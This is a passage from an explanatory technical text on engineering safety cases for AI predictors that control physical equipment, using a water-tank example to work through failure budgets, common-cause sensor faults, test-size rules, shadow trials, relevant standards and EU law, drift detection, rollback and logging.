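Sharifi and colleagues assume that a person needs at least three seconds to take over a vehicle at 30 mph, a figure from an earlier study. In that time, the car travels 40 metres. Their monitor forecasts exactly three seconds ahead, which leaves no time for the manoeuvre itself. Braking from 30 mph at 7 m/s² takes nearly two more seconds, so the warning would have to come about five seconds before the danger. However, forecasting further ahead would reduce accuracy, which was highest at the three-second horizon.

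Three seconds is also a minimum, and a design should allow for slower people. Someone who has not been watching the road must first work out what is happening. The alert at Tempe came too late for even the fastest driver to respond. Frequent false alarms probably slow people further, because an operator who has seen hundreds of them has little reason to hurry.

In the tank example, an operator who needs more than six minutes to respond cannot serve as the fallback. The software can still notify the operator at the first alarm, but it should close the inlet itself at the latest switching time unless the operator has already done so. The operator can then decide, with no deadline, when to reopen it. To decide, the operator needs to know which monitor raised the alarm, when the last trusted reading came in, and which minutes of the forecast violated the requirement.

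## Deciding whether the system may go into service and stay there

The tank now has a predictor with a calibrated margin, a monitor that closes the inlet when the measured level reaches 94 cm, and a valve that both use. Someone still has to decide whether the system is safe enough. Engineers set out the grounds for this decision in a safety case, which contains a claim that the system is acceptably safe under stated conditions, an argument for the claim, and evidence for each step.

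### A safety case for the tank

Suppose the claim is that the tank overflows at most once in 1,000 years on average, provided that water enters only through the inlet, the level rises by at most 1 cm a minute, and a technician checks the level sensor regularly. Suppose also that about once a year the tank would overflow if the inlet stayed open. Safety engineers call such an occasion a demand. The claim then holds only if the protection fails on at most 0.1 per cent of demands.

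A demand leads to an overflow if the sensor reads too low, if the predictor and the monitor both miss the danger although the sensor works, or if the valve does not close. When these probabilities are small, the total is roughly

$$P(\text{overflow on a demand}) \approx s + p\,m + v$$

where $s$ is for the sensor, $p$ for the predictor, $m$ for the monitor and $v$ for the valve. The engineer divides the tolerated 0.1 per cent among them:

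| Part | May fail on | Adds to the overflow risk | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level sensor | 0.03% of demands | 0.03% | Inspection records |
| Predictor, with a working sensor | 1% | 0.02%, together with the monitor | Tests on held-out storms |
| Monitor, with a working sensor | 2% | (counted above) | Tests of the switching rule, records of the fastest rise |
| Valve | 0.05% | 0.05% | Closing tests |
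| Total | | 0.10% | |

The predictor's 1 per cent is the share of would-be overflows it misses. An ordinary 99 per cent error bound does not establish this figure, because most of the runs it covers are harmless.

Some of the conditions may stop being true after the system goes into service. If the plant grows and there are ten demands a year instead of one, overflows become ten times as frequent even though every part works as well as before. *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems* (Valiaveedu, 2026) describes how ANSI/UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, combines the safety case with performance indicators that show when conditions have changed. For the tank, useful indicators would be the number of demands a year, the fastest rise and the valve's closing time.

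### When one sensor misleads two protections

Suppose the sensor gets dirty once in ten years on average and the technician cleans it at the next monthly check. It then stays dirty for about half a month each time, so the chance that it is dirty when a demand arrives is $0.1 \times \tfrac{1}{24}$, or 0.42 per cent.

An engineer who recorded the misses of the predictor and the monitor separately, over many demands, would find rates of about 1.4 and 2.4 per cent. Multiplying them gives 0.034 per cent, and adding the valve gives 0.084 per cent, which is within the budget. But a dirty sensor makes both miss at once, so the probability that both miss is

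$$s + (1-s)\,p\,m = 0.42\% + 0.02\% = 0.44\%$$

With the valve, the total is 0.49 per cent, nearly five times the budget. The tank would overflow about once in 200 years, rather than once in about 1,200 years, as calculated by the multiplication.

Checking the sensor every two days would cut its share to 0.03 per cent. Fitting a float switch at 94 cm that closes the inlet without using the level sensor would probably be easier. Even if the switch failed on one demand in 20, it would reduce the 0.44 per cent to 0.02 per cent and the total to about 0.07 per cent. Most of the remaining risk would then come from the valve, because all three protections need it to close.

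This calculation assumes that the switch and the sensor fail independently, and that sensor faults are no more common during demands than at other times. Mud carried in by a storm could break both assumptions. ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI in safety functions, lists ways to make failures with a shared cause less likely, including the use of different sensors, training data, hardware and development teams. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the report unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

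### How much testing a failure rate requires

If a system fails with probability $p$ in each independent trial, it passes $n$ trials in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound on $p$ is the value at which such a run of luck would have a probability of only 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3.0$. To support a claim of one failure in a million hours, engineers need about three million hours without a failure, or 342 years with one tank. They could run 342 tanks for a year instead only if the tanks failed independently, which they don't when they run the same software in the same storm. A single failure during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

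Showing that the whole tank overflows on no more than 0.1 per cent of demands would take 3,000 demands without an overflow, or 3,000 years at one demand a year. The budget makes testing more practical because engineers can test each part separately. The predictor needs about 300 test demands without a miss, the monitor 150, and the valve 6,000 closings without a failure. At ten minutes per closing, the valve test takes six weeks, but it does not show whether a valve would close after standing still and rusting for a year.

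Showing directly that the predictor and the monitor miss the same demand at most 0.02 per cent of the time would take 15,000 demands. Testing them separately takes only 450, but this assumes that their misses are independent when the sensor works, which separate tests do not check. The engineer has to argue for that independence from the design, for example by showing that the monitor uses no forecast.

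### Simulation, replay and running without authority

A simulator can produce 3,000 demands in a day, with the valve in the loop and with combinations of faults that nobody would risk in a real plant. If the system handles them all correctly, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.1 per cent on its failure probability, but only for the simulated tank. More runs do not make the simulation more realistic. If 1 per cent of real demands involve something the simulator leaves out, such as water from a hose, the real failure probability could still be as high as 1.1 per cent.

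There must therefore also be evidence that the simulator is reliable. The Bureau of Indian Standards report lists four properties to check: whether the simulator suits the purpose, can reveal the relevant faults, has correct code, and produces results that match real measurements. Physical tests are still necessary for effects that are hard to simulate, such as hardware delays in a feedback loop.

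The report also suggests making rare but severe events more common in the test data, in proportion to their risk. Engineers then have to adjust the measured failure rate to reflect how often those events really occur. Suppose storms are 5 per cent of real runs but half of the test runs, and the predictor fails in 2 per cent of storms and 0.1 per cent of calm runs. It would fail in about 1 per cent of test runs but about 0.2 per cent of real runs.

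Replaying real measurements from recorded storms avoids the errors of simulated weather. However, replaying one storm with 1,000 small changes is still evidence about only one storm, and the recorded measurements do not change in response to the system's commands.

Engineers can also run the predictor on live data without letting it control the valve. The existing controller stays in charge while the software logs what the predictor would have done. This exposes the predictor to real delays, gaps and sensor noise. It also lets engineers check some forecasts that they couldn't check in normal operation. If a forecast would have closed the inlet but the existing controller leaves it open, engineers can see what happens when the water keeps flowing.

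In 90 days, the tank's predictor would make 129,600 forecasts, enough to estimate its false-alarm rate well. But with one demand a year, there is a 78 per cent chance that the trial would include no demands and so provide no direct evidence about missed overflows. The trial also cannot show how operators or other road users would react to the predictor's decisions, so a closed-loop trial with limited authority should follow.

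### Standards and law

ISO 21448 is the road-vehicle standard for hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as those caused by the limits of a design. The forecasts in the Tempe crash are an example, since the car's software worked as specified. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) adds safety properties for AI in production road vehicles, which developers can use to support a claim that no unreasonable risk remains. A 2024 ISO draft includes clauses on designing thresholds, choosing an architecture and preparing data. The published document does not cover the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks, so developers still have to work out what evidence a trajectory predictor needs.

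TR 5469 classifies AI by what it does in the system and by how well existing safety methods cover it. If the tank's predictor closes the valve as a safety function, it belongs to usage level A1. If it only reduces how often a separate safety system has to act, it belongs to level C. A component is in class I if existing safety standards are sufficient, class II if engineers can fill the gaps with additional methods, and class III if no known methods reduce the risk enough. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards, deep learning models are more likely to be in class II or III.

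Moving the predictor to level C would make the safety case depend on simpler equipment. If the engineer gives the predictor and the monitor no credit, the float switch and the valve must each fail on no more than 0.05 per cent of demands. A switch that fails once in 20 demands would be far too unreliable, so the plant would have to buy better switches or install duplicates. A mistake in the neural network could then no longer undermine the claim, provided that the network cannot interfere with the switch or increase the number of demands.

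TR 5469 describes methods but sets no requirements. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. The comment period for the committee draft of the third part, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed on 11 April 2026.

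The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partners in six other countries have issued guidance on using AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. The guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), recommends testing an AI system on dedicated test equipment first, then on realistic systems outside production, and only then in the plant. It also recommends that operators set thresholds at which the plant returns to a non-AI system. CISA considers large language models almost certainly unsuitable for safety decisions.

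The guidance also recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, which is sensible for a slow process. The tank's inlet has to close without waiting for approval, but the plant can require a person's approval to install a new model.

The EU AI Act is the only one of these texts that is itself law. Under its 2024 version, AI safety components are high-risk if they are used in operating road traffic or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act requires high-risk systems to have risk management, technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight, and appropriate accuracy and robustness. A predictor that protects a public water tank could fall under these rules, but a load forecaster used only to plan generation might not, because the 2024 recitals describe such safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or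 property.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation dated 8 July and in force since 27 July, changed the timetable. The date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the EU's harmonised safety legislation. Road vehicles come mainly under their own approval rules.

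| Document | Covers | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Road vehicles, hazards without a fault | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in production road vehicles | Voluntary on the same terms, and due for revision |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in and around safety functions | Information only |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | The same field, with requirements | In preparation |
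| CISA guidance | AI in operational technology | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act | High-risk AI, including some infrastructure safety components | Binding law, with high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

### Retraining, new sensors and drift

A retrained predictor is a new predictor, even if the code around it stays the same, so its count of failure-free hours restarts at zero. The Bureau of Indian Standards report explains that a partial retest is risky because data added to reduce one risk can also change how the network handles others. More storm data might improve storm forecasts but worsen forecasts for a failed outlet pump.

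Engineers can test the new model on the stored calibration runs to get a new error bound without waiting for new weather. The plant therefore has to keep those runs out of the new model's training data too.

Each new version should also be compared with the original, as Valiaveedu recommends for systems that keep learning. If engineers accept any new model whose forecasts are at most 0.5 cm lower than its predecessor's, the forecasts could be 3 cm lower than the original ones after six updates. If the original had no bias, that 3 cm drop would raise the overflow risk at the old trip level from 1 to about 5.8 per cent, even though every update passed its test. The classification in TR 5469 allows learning during operation only for AI that cannot affect the safety function.

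Replacing a sensor can have the same effect without any change to the software if the new sensor reads lower than the old one. Running both sensors side by side for a few days would reveal the offset.

| Change | What it can affect | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained predictor | Any forecast, including those that were good before | All held-out events, the error bound, the trip level and closed-loop behaviour |
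| New level sensor | Offset, noise and delay | Both sensors side by side, then the error bound and the monitor |
| New valve or pump | Closing time and response to commands | Closing time, forecast errors and the switching level |
| New trip level | Which situations the system meets, and how often it acts | Closed-loop behaviour, false alarms and the error bound |

Gradual drift has no known start date, so engineers need a rule for detecting it. The inputs may change (data drift), as when a wet season brings higher levels, or the same inputs may lead to a different outcome (concept drift), as when the outlet pump wears out. Suppose engineers check one forecast a day against a 99 per cent bound and investigate after four misses in 90 days. If the true miss rate is still 1 per cent, they will investigate in about 1.3 per cent of 90-day periods. But if it has risen to 5 per cent, they will still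 miss the change in about a third of them. Counting misses is therefore a slow way to detect drift, and the average of the one-minute errors should give an earlier warning.

### When to roll back

Before releasing a new version, engineers should write down the conditions for rolling it back, because after the release they will be under pressure to keep it running. For the tank, these conditions could be a missed demand, more misses than the drift rule allows, or more needless closures than the operators can handle. After a missed demand, the plant should switch to the fallback immediately, before anyone investigates.

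The previous model is a safe replacement only if the new model caused the problem. If the pump has worn out, the old model will be wrong too, and the plant should stay on the fallback. If a technician has since replaced the sensor, the old model may expect readings with a different offset. The plant should therefore store the model, its scaling constants, the sensor corrections, the error bound and the trip level as one version, and check that they still match the equipment before restoring them.

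### What to log

After an incident, an investigator has to find out what the predictor received, what it forecast and why the decision rule acted or did not. CISA recommends logging timestamps, inputs and outputs, and marking actions by the AI so that nobody confuses them with those of a person or another machine. To reconstruct a forecast exactly, the tank's log also needs:

- the raw readings and the values that the model received after filtering, scaling and filling of gaps
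- the time of each measurement and the time at which it reached the software
- the versions of the model, software and settings, and the random seed if the model uses one
- the forecast for every minute, with its error bound and the trip level in force
- the state of each monitor, the command, the measured valve position and any action by an operator

The log has to include forecasts that caused no action, because when the predictor misses an overflow, none of the forecasts leading up to it caused any. The tank can store every forecast, since a year of them takes up about 0.84 gigabytes if each needs 200 eight-byte numbers. A car with several cameras cannot keep everything, so it has to save the period around certain events. Those events should include hard braking, a takeover by the driver and any collision, because a predictor that fails to predict a danger will not raise an alarm that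 could trigger the recording.

Before they need the log, engineers can test it by picking an old forecast at random and recomputing it from the stored data. If the result differs from the original by more than rounding error, the log is missing something that affects the forecast.
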